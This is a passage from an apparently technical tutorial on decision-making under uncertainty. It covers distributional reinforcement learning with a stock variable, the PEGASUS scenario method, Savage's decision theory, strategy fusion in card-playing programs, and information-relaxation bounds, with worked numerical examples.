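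Some utilities don't require the stock. If f(x) = −exp(−λx), with λ positive, then a stock of w multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor exp(−λw), so it can't change the choice. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a proof that, in problems with a last step and no discounting, this approach can optimise only exponential and linear utilities without the stock.

### Which objectives the method can optimise

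With the stock, the method can optimise any expected utility if the problem has a last step and no discounting. In other cases, Ávila Pires and colleagues impose up to three conditions on how the decision-maker ranks distributions of x.

*Indifference to mixtures* requires that if one plan is at least as good as another from every combination of state and stock, it remains at least as good when chance picks the combination. Every expected utility satisfies this condition. Diamond's preference for the coin violates the same kind of condition.

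*Indifference to γ* requires that multiplying all the amounts by γ never reverses a preference. Suppose someone wants the best chance of an amount above 2. They prefer a guaranteed 3 to an even chance of 5 or 0. With γ = 0.5, these become a guaranteed 1.5 and an even chance of 2.5 or 0, and the preference reverses. They can avoid this by starting with a stock of −2 and aiming for a total above 0, because multiplying by γ never changes whether a number is positive.

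*Lipschitz continuity* means that a small change in the distribution causes at most a proportionally small change in its value. The guarantee for discounted problems with no last step requires this condition as well as the other two.

The first two conditions aren't enough on their own, as the following example shows. A decision-maker can take a reward of 1, which ends the problem, or wait and face the same choice again. They care only about the probability that the return is above 0. Waiting one step doesn't lower that probability, because a discounted reward is still positive. A method that looks one step ahead and assumes the best choice afterwards therefore assigns the same value to waiting and to taking the reward. If it breaks the tie in favour of waiting, the decision-maker waits forever and gets nothing. Whether the third condition, Lipschitz continuity, is strictly necessary is an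 open question.

| Aim | f(x) | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | x | With or without a last step |
| Smallest average distance from a target | −\|x\| | With or without a last step |
| Smallest average shortfall below a target | The smaller of x and 0 | With or without a last step |
| Best chance of exceeding a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | With a last step |
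| Smallest average squared distance from a target | −x² | With a last step |
| Best chance of exceeding a target by a margin c | 1 if x > c, otherwise 0 | With a last step and no discounting |

In every row with a target, the initial stock is the negative of the target. For many expected utilities, we can also turn the objective into ordinary rewards, as with the square root. When f(x) = −|x|, the reward for a step is |c| − |c + r|, how much closer the payment brings the stock to 0.

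Working with distributions also makes it possible to optimise some objectives that no reward can express. One such objective assigns 1 to a plan if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, so every risk of a loss is equally unacceptable. An even chance of following a plan worth 1 or a plan worth 0 carries a risk of loss, so it is worth 0, whereas an expected utility would value it at ½. The method can still optimise this objective when there is a last step and no discounting.

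### Risk measures on the return

A risk measure assigns one number to the whole distribution of returns. The warehouse examples use value-at-risk, which has two forms. The decision-maker can fix a target and maximise the probability of exceeding it, or fix a probability and find the highest target they can exceed with that probability. Neither form accounts for how far bad results fall below the target.

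Conditional value-at-risk is the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. Take the ticket, which returns 10 on heads and 0 on tails. With τ = 0.8, the worst 80% of cases are the 50% that land tails and another 30% that land heads. Holding therefore scores (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75, so the owner should sell for 4. With τ = 0.9, holding scores about 4.44, so the owner should hold. Holding and selling tie at τ = 5/6.

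This measure isn't an expected utility, but we can maximise it by solving a series of problems with expected utilities. For any policy, the conditional value-at-risk of the return G is the highest value of

−c₀ + (1/τ) · E[the smaller of c₀ + G and 0]

over all initial stocks c₀. For holding with τ = 0.8, the best initial stock is −10, which gives 10 + (1/0.8) × (½ × (−10)) = 3.75, as before. The decision-maker finds the best policy for each initial stock, works out this expression, and chooses the stock with the highest result. In practice this means trying a grid of values, and Ávila Pires and colleagues offer no general rule for how wide the grid should be.

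After the first move, the decision-maker keeps updating that stock. Calculating a new conditional value-at-risk at each step would wrongly ignore the gains and losses that have already occurred. Machina's mother has to remember the first toss for much the same reason.

An optimistic version averages the best fraction τ of outcomes. It suits a search for new algorithms, where one exceptional result is valuable and the searcher can discard the failures.

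### What the experiments found

Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN, a learning program that uses a neural network to estimate the distribution of returns and takes the stock as an input. They first tested it on four-by-four grids, where it moves between cells and collects rewards.

In one grid with γ = 0.997, the program could combine rewards of 2 and −1 to reach a target. It was trained 30 times, and each trained version was given eight targets between −8 and 7. The average returns were usually close to the targets, such as 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for −8. In another grid with γ = 0.5, the program learned to delay collecting a reward until discounting had reduced it to the requested size.

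When optimizing conditional value-at-risk, the program took a safe route for small τ and chose a riskier route with a higher average return more often as τ increased. It sometimes got a return of 0, a poor result for any τ. In those runs, errors in the estimates made every move look equally good, so the program moved at random. The stock often started below 0, and repeated division by γ lowered it further until no future reward could make up the shortfall.

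The program also had trouble with an aim that combined finishing quickly with collecting a minimum reward. It often took longer than necessary, apparently because small errors in estimating the shortfall strongly affected its choices.

The hardest test was the video game Pong, where the program had to achieve a requested score difference after discounting. Over 12 training runs, it averaged −3.97 for a target of −4 and 1.90 for a target of 2, but only 2.26 for a target of 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of high scores.

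They also had to shorten each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. The program makes 15 moves per second, so even with γ = 0.997, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only about 0.32. A point scored after a minute changes it by about 0.07, and by then the program can do little to affect whether it reaches the target.

Training required examples with many different stocks. In Pong, the ball's movement doesn't depend on the stock, so Ávila Pires and colleagues could take a recorded sequence, replace its first stock with a random one and recalculate the later ones. They couldn't reproduce their Pong results without this step. This shortcut would fail in a problem where the stock affects what happens next, such as one where a gambler must leave the table when the money runs out.

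## Writing the random generator's state into the context

The warehouse manager's enlarged state recorded each random result after it happened. We can instead store the random generator's state in the context before the move, so that the move and the context together determine the outcome.

For the ticket, we draw a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 before the owner decides. The coin will land heads if p is below 0.5 and tails otherwise. Then u(hold, p) is exactly 10 when p is below 0.5 and exactly 0 when it isn't, while u(sell, p) is always 4. The owner doesn't know p and has to average over it:

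∫₀¹ u(hold, p) dp = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

This is the same 5 as before. Like the coin under the cup, p determines every score but stays hidden, so the owner's choice must not depend on it. Letting the choice depend on p would wrongly raise the average to 7, an error the next section examines.

### The PEGASUS construction

Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, applied this idea to whole Markov decision processes, including those in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. They wanted to search for a good policy using a model of the process, even when there are infinitely many states. Their construction has these steps:

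1. Find a function g(s, a, p) that returns a next state. If p is uniform on [0, 1], g(s, a, p) must equal s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).
2. Replace each state s with (s, p₁, p₂, …), where the list holds one random number for every future step.
3. If the decision-maker makes move a, let the next state be (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …). Each step uses up the first number on the list.
4. Give the new state the same reward as s.
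5. At the start, draw s as in the original problem and draw the numbers independently and uniformly.
6. Let each policy act in (s, p₁, p₂, …) as it would act in s.

All the randomness now comes before the first move, and every later transition is deterministic.

With finitely many next states, we get g by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per state, each as long as that state's probability. When the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, for example, p below 0.4 can mean that the battery runs out and p of 0.4 or more that it doesn't. For a normally distributed result, g can be the inverse of the cumulative distribution function, which turns p = 0.5 into the mean and p = 0.975 into a value about 1.96 standard deviations above it. Alton notes in *PEGASUS for Helicopter Control* that most computer simulations already contain such a function. These simulations call a random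 number generator internally, so the programmer only has to make its numbers an explicit input.

### Why every policy keeps its expected value

Suppose the process has reached state s after t steps. The decision-maker's past observations and moves depend on the starting state and p₁ to pₜ, but not on the next number, pₜ₊₁, which is independent of all of these. Given s and the chosen move a, pₜ₊₁ is therefore still uniform, so the next state g(s, a, pₜ₊₁) has the original probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The same argument applies at every step, so each sequence of states and moves is as likely in the new problem as in the old one.

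The rewards are also the same, so the return has the same distribution under both versions. The argument holds for policies that remember earlier observations and for policies that choose at random using an independent source of random numbers. It fails for a policy that depends on numbers still on the list.

### Comparing policies in fixed scenarios

Ng and Jordan call a policy good if its average return over a sample of starting states is high. A scenario is a starting state together with its list of random numbers. We draw m scenarios once, run each policy through all of them, and average that policy's returns. Each run is deterministic, so the same policy always gets the same estimate on the same scenarios.

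Suppose the robot starts with a high battery and acts for three steps, without discounting. One policy always searches, and the other searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. The rewards and probabilities are the same as before. A search leaves a high battery high if p is below 0.5, and it drains a low battery, for a reward of −3, if p is below 0.4.

| Random numbers | Always search | Recharge when low |
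|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Backward induction gives true values of 3.9 and 4.5, so these four scenarios rank the policies correctly.

Fixed scenarios can also make comparisons fairer. Suppose one ticket pays 10 on heads, another pays 11 on heads, and both pay nothing on tails. If we toss a separate coin for each, the worse ticket pays more a quarter of the time, but it never does if we use the same toss for both.

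Alton also points out that the estimate is an ordinary deterministic function of the policy, so we can maximise it with standard methods. If the policy has adjustable numbers and the estimate changes smoothly with them, we can use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves those numbers in the direction that increases the estimate fastest. It can get stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

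### How many scenarios are enough

For a single policy, the error of an average over m scenarios shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The payment for holding the ticket has a standard deviation of 5, so an average over 100 scenarios has a standard error of 0.5. But a search compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate, which may be high because the scenarios happened to favor that policy, so all the estimates must be accurate at once.

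Ng and Jordan prove a guarantee of this kind for problems with two available moves. It depends on how flexible the policies are, measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, the largest number of situations for which the policies can produce every possible pattern of the two moves. Suppose a shopkeeper's policies are all of the form "reorder whenever stock is below some threshold". At any one stock level, some thresholds lead to a reorder and others don't. But for any two stock levels, such as 3 and 7, no threshold leads to a reorder at only the higher one, so d is 1.

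Given a tolerance ε and a small failure probability δ, the theorem guarantees that if m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's estimate is within ε of its true value. The required m grows at most polynomially with d, log(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ) and the largest reward divided by ε. When the guarantee holds, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best available policy, because its estimate can be up to ε too high and the best policy's estimate up to ε too low.

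We can see roughly why a long problem doesn't need an enormous sample. With two moves and H steps, a scenario contains at most 1 + 2 + … + 2ᴴ⁻¹ = 2ᴴ − 1 points at which a policy might have to choose. For m scenarios that makes fewer than m2ᴴ points. A standard result in statistics then limits the number of different ways in which the policies can behave at those points to (m2ᴴ)ᵈ. The sample size has to grow with the logarithm of this number,

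d(log m + H log 2)

which increases only in proportion to H. With d = 1 and 1,000 scenarios, it is about 13.8 for ten steps and 20.8 for twenty. An earlier method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng had bounds that grew exponentially with the number of steps.

The two-move theorem needs further conditions to extend to infinitely many moves, as the next section explains. If the process has no last step, we also have to cut each scenario off somewhere. We discuss where later, when we consider how far to look ahead.

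### The grid, the bicycle and the helicopter

In 2000, Ng and Jordan tried PEGASUS on a small grid world and on an existing bicycle simulator. According to Alton's summary, the rider had to reach a goal 1 km away by turning the handlebars and shifting their weight. The policy used 15 features of the state, chosen by hand but not fine-tuned, and the search improved it by gradient ascent.

The rider also earned rewards for progress towards the goal. An untrained rider would almost never reach it, so without these rewards nearly every policy would score the same on a small set of scenarios, and the scores could not guide the search.

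Ng, Kim and colleagues later taught a helicopter to hover and to fly manoeuvres from a competition for radio-controlled models (*Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*). They fitted a random model of the helicopter's motion and used it for learning. Alton explains that the data came from flights by a human pilot and that PEGASUS then searched for a neural-network policy. Both gradient ascent and a random walk through the possible policies worked. The scenarios existed only in the simulation, and the motion of the real helicopter did not depend on the stored lists.

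### Savage's states and acts

Savage's theory has the same structure, with the state of the world in place of the seed. An act assigns an outcome (or "consequence") to each state. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out no relevant aspect. In his example, someone making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Savage gives the consequences, and we add illustrative utilities in brackets.

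| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet and five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet and a good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

Every cell has a definite utility, just as u(hold, p) does, and the cook averages along each row. If q is the probability that the egg is rotten, the three acts are worth 10 − 10q, 9 − 2q and 7 + q. The cook should break the egg into the bowl if q is below 1/8, use the saucer if q is between 1/8 and 2/3, and throw the egg away if q is above 2/3.

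The cook might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage handles this by splitting the states further. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet, which makes four states. Every act again has a definite consequence in each state. In PEGASUS, this corresponds to storing another random number.

Savage treats a sequence of decisions as a single choice of a plan. "Break the egg into the bowl" becomes several acts, such as "break the egg into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". In a sequential problem, an act is therefore a policy, and a state is a starting position together with a complete list of random numbers. The policy and the state together determine the entire history and its utility.

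Nobody could carry this out in full. If there are two possible moves and a coin toss at each of ten steps, a plan has to prescribe a move after every possible series of earlier tosses. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such series and so 2¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 308 digits. Savage calls the idea of planning a whole life this way "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody could use the method to plan a picnic or play a game of chess. He proposes working with small worlds that leave out most distinctions, which are discussed further in the section on partial descriptions.

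### The state must not depend on the act

Karni et al. describe Savage's states as contingencies that are unknown to decision-makers and outside their control. If an act can change how likely the states are, choosing by the table leads to bad decisions.

An example adapted from *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) illustrates the point. A manager has a bet that pays 100 if a colleague's employee gets promoted. The chance of promotion is 1/2, but the manager can raise it to 3/4 by writing a recommendation, which takes effort worth 5.

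If the states are "promoted" and "not promoted", writing gives 95 and −5, while not writing gives 100 and 0. Not writing is better in both states, so someone using this table would choose not to write. But writing is worth 0.75 × 100 − 5 = 70 on average, while not writing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50.

The construction with g corrects the table. The employee gets promoted with a recommendation if p is below 0.75 and without one if p is below 0.5.

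| Act | p below 0.5 | p from 0.5 to 0.75 | p above 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 95 | 95 | −5 | 70 |
| Don't write | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In the middle column, the employee gets promoted only with a recommendation. Each state now describes what would happen under either act, and the manager cannot influence p. Her recommendation matters because it changes the outcome that g produces from p. PEGASUS meets Savage's requirement automatically because it draws the random numbers before the first move.

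Baccelli qualifies the common view that Savage's framework fails whenever people can influence events. He considers an observer who sees which bets a person chooses but not what the person does to affect the results. In a simple case, the bettor values each bet at the highest expected utility that any available action can give it. Suppose the manager has full control over her employee's promotion and compares two bets. Both pay 100 if the employee is not promoted, but on promotion one pays 50 and the other pays 0. She is indifferent between them because she will block the promotion and collect 100 either way. This violates one of Savage's axioms, but the observer can still describe her choices among bets with a well-behaved model. Baccelli's point is about describing behaviour, and the manager still needs the larger table to decide whether to write.

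### Aumann's objection and Savage's reply

Savage wanted to derive a person's beliefs from their choices. If someone would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, they presumably think the first event more likely. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the prize might not be worth the same in both events. Jacques Drèze later printed the correspondence, including *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987).

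*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) develops Aumann's example of Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his honest opinion of her chances before she decides. A decision theorist offers him bets to find out what he thinks her chances are.

Suppose he thinks her chance of survival is 1/2. An amount x is worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies, because he would become more cautious without her. He can place a prize of 100 either on her death or on her surviving and an unrelated one-in-five draw succeeding, which has a probability of 0.1. The prize is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 on her death and 0.1 × 100 = 10 on the other event, so he picks the less likely event. With a prize of 9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he picks her death. The size of the prize therefore changes which event his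 bets suggest he finds more likely.

If grief turns him against worldly goods altogether, money might have a utility of −x after her death. He would then prefer a prize that depends on an impossible event to one that depends on her death, as though he thought the impossible event more likely.

Savage's axioms rule out both patterns, so the theorist would at least notice that something was wrong. A third possibility leaves no trace. Let money be worth x if she lives and x/2 if she dies. Mr Smith's bets then look exactly like those of a man who values money equally in both cases and believes that her chance of survival is 2/3. In general, we can replace the probabilities π(s) with any other positive probabilities φ(s) and the utility u(x) with

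uₛ(x) = (π(s)/φ(s)) · u(x)

without changing the value of any bet, because φ(s)uₛ(x) = π(s)u(x) in every state. Choices reveal only the product of probability and utility.

This is serious for Mrs Smith, who may agree to the operation because of a wrong number. It matters much less when the probabilities are already known. In the seed construction, p is uniform by definition, and a utility function can depend on both p and the outcome without making the average ambiguous. Baccelli notes that insurance economists routinely let the value of money depend on health.

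Savage's reply to Aumann relied on his definition of a consequence as anything that may happen to the person. His book suggests calling consequences "states of the person". A sum of money is then only part of a consequence. "Has 100 and a living wife" and "has 100 and is a widower" are different consequences, so Mr Smith can give them different utilities that don't vary with the state of the world.

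Savage's proof requires preferences about impossible acts, which is the same problem that redescription caused for Machina's mother. One such act gives Mr Smith a living wife in the state where the operation has killed her. Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious but was willing to accept it and consider such acts. That seems reasonable for someone who treats the theory as a way to organise decisions, but it is a weak basis for claiming that bets alone reveal beliefs.

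### Leaving some of the chance unresolved

A context can leave the outcome partly to chance. In Francis Anscombe and Aumann's version of the theory, each state leads to a lottery instead of a definite consequence. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains that the lottery takes place only after the state occurs, and that one can value it using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

This works for the ticket whose coin has either a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of heads. If the context contains the coin's weighting but not the toss, holding is worth 2 in one state and 8 in the other. If the two states are equally likely, the average is again 5. Adding p to the context would split each of these values into tens and zeros. A modeller can therefore store only the randomness that the utility function depends on and average over the rest.

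### Whether the world has to be deterministic

Philosophers disagree about whether chance is a feature of the world. On the propensity view, which the HET Website associates mainly with Karl Popper, a probability is a tendency of nature to produce a particular result on a single trial. Critics reply that events such as coin tosses seem random only because we know too little about them.

The seed construction doesn't require either side to be right. The proof that policies keep their values compares the probabilities of histories and doesn't assume that p existed before the toss. Even if the result isn't determined until the last moment, we can model it as though it had been stored beforehand.

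A model of this kind can still be wrong about what would have happened under a different choice. Suppose an owner chooses between tickets A and B, each with an even chance of paying 10. In one model, both pay when p is below 0.5. In another, A pays when p is below 0.5 and B pays otherwise. Every policy has the same expected payment in both models. But suppose the owner hates to see the rejected ticket win. When the chosen ticket loses, the rejected one also loses in the first model but wins in the second. To score a move for this owner, we have to know how the two tickets' results are related. If B's coin is tossed only when the owner picks B, and its result is pure chance, there may be no fact about what B would have paid for g to represent.

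Similar care is needed if the decision-maker values chances themselves, as Bob did when his father tossed a coin for the watch. Once the context contains p, the outcome is certain relative to that context, so a utility function that calculated the chance from p would class every toss as unfair. It should instead calculate the chance from the original state and move, as the proportion of values of p for which g gives Bob the watch.

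### Real generator states and fictional seeds

A computer game can actually store the source of its randomness, as the internal number of a pseudorandom generator. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that updates this number and uses it to produce results that look random. Suppose a toy generator simulates coin tosses using an integer x from 0 to 15. At each toss, it replaces x with the remainder when 5x + 3 is divided by 16, and the toss is heads if the new x is below 8.

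Starting from 7, the generator moves to 6, 1, 8 and 11, so the next four tosses are heads, heads, tails and tails. If the context includes the 7, holding a ticket on the next toss has a utility of exactly 10. Averaged over all 16 possible starting numbers, its utility is 5, because eight of them give heads.

With real generators, we can test claims about what would have happened by saving the internal number, making one move, then restoring the number and making another. The comparison works best if every move uses equally many random numbers. If holding uses one and selling uses none, the next customer in the game may behave differently after a sale because the number that would have decided the coin flip is used for the customer instead.

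A fictional seed, such as the p we assigned to a physical coin, has no stored value to recover. If the coin lands heads, we learn only that p was below 0.5. We could instead have chosen a g that turned high values of p into heads, and no observation of the coin would contradict that choice.

The two kinds of seed can also give different expected values. PEGASUS assumes the numbers on its list are independent, but the toy generator's tosses aren't. Of the generator's 16 possible starting numbers, 10 make the next two tosses agree. A ticket that pays 10 when they agree is therefore worth 6.25 with this generator, compared with 5 for independent tosses. Good generators have far more internal states and much weaker patterns, but getting exact values for a particular program still requires averaging over its actual states.

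Savage's theory assumes that a person is never uncertain about mathematical facts that logic can settle, such as the digits of π. When a player knows the generator and can see its state, the next toss is such a fact, so the theory implies that the player already knows it. A real player who can't do the arithmetic may have no idea what the toss will be, and would sensibly go on treating it as random.

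## Errors that arise when random numbers are visible or reused

Suppose someone picks the better move for each value of the stored number p, holding the ticket when p is below 0.5 and selling it otherwise, and then averages the results. They get

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

The owner can't see p, so the best they can do is hold, which is worth 5. The calculation takes the maximum before the average, when it should take the average first. For any utility function,

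E[ max u(move, p) ] ≥ max E[ u(move, p) ]

where each maximum is over the moves. For every p, the best move for that p is at least as good as any move we fix in advance.

The value of 7 is correct if the owner can look at the coin before choosing. Looking first is therefore worth at most 2, the difference between the two values.

Programmers can make this mistake by accident when a program tries out moves on a copy of the game that includes the random generator's internal number. With the toy generator from the previous section and a starting number of 7, the next toss is heads in every copy, so the program values holding at 10 and refuses an offer of 9. An obvious symptom is that repeated trials of the same move always give the same result. The program will also do better on the computer than with a physical coin. Giving each copy a new random seed before the trial starts prevents this.

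### Hindsight optimisation

Some planning methods use foresight deliberately, because a problem without chance is much easier to solve. One of them is hindsight optimisation, which Yoon and colleagues applied to planning under uncertainty in 2008. To score a move, the program does the following:

1. Draw random numbers for all future chance events.
2. Make the move, then find the best later moves for someone who knows those numbers.
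3. Repeat with new numbers and average the results.

The program then makes the move with the highest average. It keeps the move it is scoring the same for every draw, so that move can't depend on the random numbers, and only the later moves benefit from foresight. Holding the ticket scores 5 and selling it scores 4, and both scores are correct.

This is enough to cause bad decisions. Suppose the owner can also pay 1 to keep the offer of 4 open until tomorrow. They will know no more tomorrow than today, so waiting is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Hindsight optimisation assumes that tomorrow they will choose as if they knew how the coin lands, so it values waiting at 7 − 1 = 6. Because 6 is more than the 5 available today, the program pays the fee. It faces the same choice each day and keeps paying for as long as the buyer allows.

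Foresight also makes information look worthless. Suppose waiting is free, and the owner can pay 1 to see how the coin landed before choosing. Paying is worth 7 − 1 = 6, more than the 5 from holding blindly. But hindsight optimisation assigns a value of 7 to waiting without looking, so the program never pays to look.

To avoid both mistakes, we must require the later moves to be the same in any two situations the decision-maker can't tell apart.

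### Strategy fusion in card games

In bridge and skat, players can't see one another's cards. Many programs for these games generate a possible deal, solve it as if every card were face up, repeat this for other deals, and then play the card with the best average result. This method is called Perfect Information Monte Carlo, and the deal corresponds to the seed.

Ian Frank and David Basin criticised the method in 1998 for an error they called strategy fusion. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the error with a small tree. A player can go right and win for certain. If they go left, they must later choose between a move that wins only in world 1 and a move that wins only in world 2, without knowing which world they are in. If the worlds are equally likely, and a win is worth 1 and a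 loss −1, going left is worth 0. The program solves each world separately and finds a win on the left in both, so it rates left and right equally. Sampling more worlds doesn't help, because the program makes the same mistake in each.

Long and colleagues point out that the program chooses wrongly only if another move is better. If going right were certain to lose, going left would be correct, even though the program would overestimate its value.

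A program can also undervalue a move if it attributes foresight to an opponent. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can leave with a payoff of −0.6 or choose rock, paper or scissors. The second player then chooses without seeing the first player's choice. Playing is worth 0 on average if both players choose at random. A program that solves each case separately assumes that the second player will always find the winning reply, so it values playing at −1 and leaves.

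How much strategy fusion reduces performance depends on the game. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998), the sampling method solved 66% of a set of bridge problems, while a method designed for hidden information solved over 95%. Strategy fusion may not explain the whole gap, because the sampling method also ignores what an opponent's play reveals about the hidden cards.

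However, a bridge program based mainly on sampling was roughly as strong as human experts by 2001. Long and colleagues also measured the method's mistakes in skat with three tricks left. About 15% of deals are still undecided at that point, and the mistakes lose an average of 0.42 tournament points per undecided deal. That comes to about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 778. This figure leaves out any mistakes made earlier in the game.

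To find out when the method fails, Long and colleagues generated artificial games and compared its play with nearly optimal play. It did worst when the last move often decided who won. They suggest that in such games the program treats the important decisions as always coming later, and its early moves as if they didn't matter. The same error makes the owner keep paying to wait.

Arjonilla and colleagues reduce strategy fusion by postponing the point at which the program assumes that all the cards are visible. For the first few moves, the program must choose the same move in all situations that look the same to the player. After that, it solves each sampled deal with the cards face up. They prove that postponing this point never increases the number of situations with strategy fusion and that, in a finite game, postponing it far enough removes strategy fusion. Their measure counts these situations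 but doesn't account for how much each one worsens play. Postponing the point further also takes many more samples, which limits how far the program can go.

### Charging a penalty for foresight

A value that assumes foresight is never below the best achievable value, so it is a useful upper bound. For the ticket, no policy can earn more than 7 on average. In a large problem, we often have a policy that seems reasonable but cannot find the best one. We can simulate our policy to estimate what it earns, then compare that with the bound. *Benchmarking & Information Relaxation* (Jiang, El Shar and Lai, 2018) explains that a policy that earns 80% of the bound must earn at least 80% of the best possible value.

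*Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) calls this approach an information relaxation, because it relaxes the rule that a decision can depend only on what the decision-maker knows at the time. But according to *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown and Smith, 2022), the bound is often very loose if there is no penalty for using future information.

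We can tighten the bound by revealing less. Suppose the ticket's coin is equally likely to have a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of heads. If we reveal the weighting but not the toss, the owner sells for 4 in the first case and holds for an expected 8 in the second. The bound is then 6 instead of 7.

We can also charge a penalty z for using foresight. The penalty must average zero or less for every policy that doesn't use any. Let r(π) be the total reward of such a policy π, and z(π) its penalty. Then

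E[r(π)] ≤ E[r(π) − z(π)] ≤ E[ max (r − z) ]

where the maximum is over sequences of moves chosen with full knowledge of the random numbers. The first inequality holds because π's average penalty is at most zero. The second holds because someone with foresight could simply copy π. The quantity on the right is therefore an upper bound for every policy without foresight.

For the ticket, let the penalty for holding be the actual payment minus the expected payment of 5. It is 5 on heads and −5 on tails, so it averages zero for an owner who can't see the coin. Selling has no penalty.

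| Move | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, after the penalty | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Sell | 4 | 4 |

Holding is now better however the coin lands, so foresight brings no advantage and the bound is exactly 5. In a problem with many steps, the ideal penalty at each step is the realized value of the next position minus its expected value. Jiang and colleagues show that this penalty always makes the bound exact.

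The ideal penalty requires the optimal values, which would make a bound unnecessary, so in practice people use estimates. Suppose someone estimates that a winning ticket is worth 6 instead of 10, with an expected value of 3. Their penalty for holding is 3 on heads and −3 on tails. After the penalty, holding is worth 7 on heads and 3 on tails, so a person with foresight holds on heads, sells on tails and averages 5.5. This bound is still valid because the penalty averages zero without foresight, and 5.5 is much closer to 5 than the original 7.

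Brown and colleagues used the method to manage inventory when demand was unknown and changing, and to value financial options. In both cases, they report tight bounds with little extra computation.

### Tuning a policy on a few scenarios

A PEGASUS policy acts without information about future random numbers, but the person choosing between policies sees how each one performs on the stored random numbers, so the choice of policy still uses some information about those numbers.

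Suppose the ticket's owner stores a few tosses, calculates the average amount that holding would have earned on them, and holds if that average is at least 4. The table gives the owner's estimate for the move they choose and that move's true value, both averaged over the possible sets of stored tosses.

| Stored tosses | Average estimate for the chosen move | Average true value of that move |
|---|---|---|
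| 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 5.24 | 4.83 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 4.98 |

With one stored toss, the owner holds if it is heads and sells if it is tails, so the estimate is 7, the same as with foresight. More tosses bring the estimate closer to the true value.

The problem gets worse with more policies to choose from. Suppose we test 100 policies that are all worth 5, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 6.25 on average.

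With very flexible policies, adding scenarios may not help. Suppose the ticket in each scenario has a different serial number, and the policy may depend on it. After seeing the results, we can make a list of the winning serial numbers and write a policy that holds those tickets and sells all others. This policy will average about 7 in the stored scenarios, however many there are, but it will earn only 4 on new tickets, because their serial numbers aren't on the list and it sells every one.

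To detect overfitting, we can test the chosen policy on fresh scenarios. The policy doesn't depend on the new random numbers, so its average over them isn't biased upward. In the ticket example, 400 new scenarios give a standard error of 0.25 for holding. If the policy does much worse than it did in the original scenarios, we should tune it again with more scenarios or choose from simpler policies. We then need another fresh set for the next test, because the last test's results influenced our choice.

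### Why simple policies may not be enough

Ng and Jordan guarantee accurate estimates when only two moves are available, but they prove that this guarantee doesn't extend to infinitely many moves. With infinitely many, the estimates can fail even for policies as simple as always making the same move.

Suppose someone can choose one of infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. We write p in binary, and ticket k pays 10 if the kth digit after the point is 0. Every ticket then pays with probability ½ and is worth 5.

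Now suppose we store ten values of p. Each ticket has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning in all ten scenarios. Since there are infinitely many tickets, some will win in all ten, and we will estimate their value at 10. The same thing happens with a million scenarios. The estimate for any one ticket gets more accurate as we add scenarios, but there are always other tickets with estimates that are wrong by 5.

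This happens because of how we defined g, the function that turns a random number into a result. We could instead have made every ticket pay when p is below 0.5. Each ticket would have the same chance of winning, but the estimates would all be equal and become accurate together. Ng and Jordan's guarantee for infinitely many moves therefore requires a limit on how complicated g can be. It also requires small changes in the state or move to have only small effects.

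### Results that depend on how the moves are coupled

The two versions of g give each ticket the same probabilities but differ in which tickets win together. This relationship between the results of different moves is called a coupling. The probabilities for each move don't determine the coupling, so a programmer who writes g may choose one without realising it.

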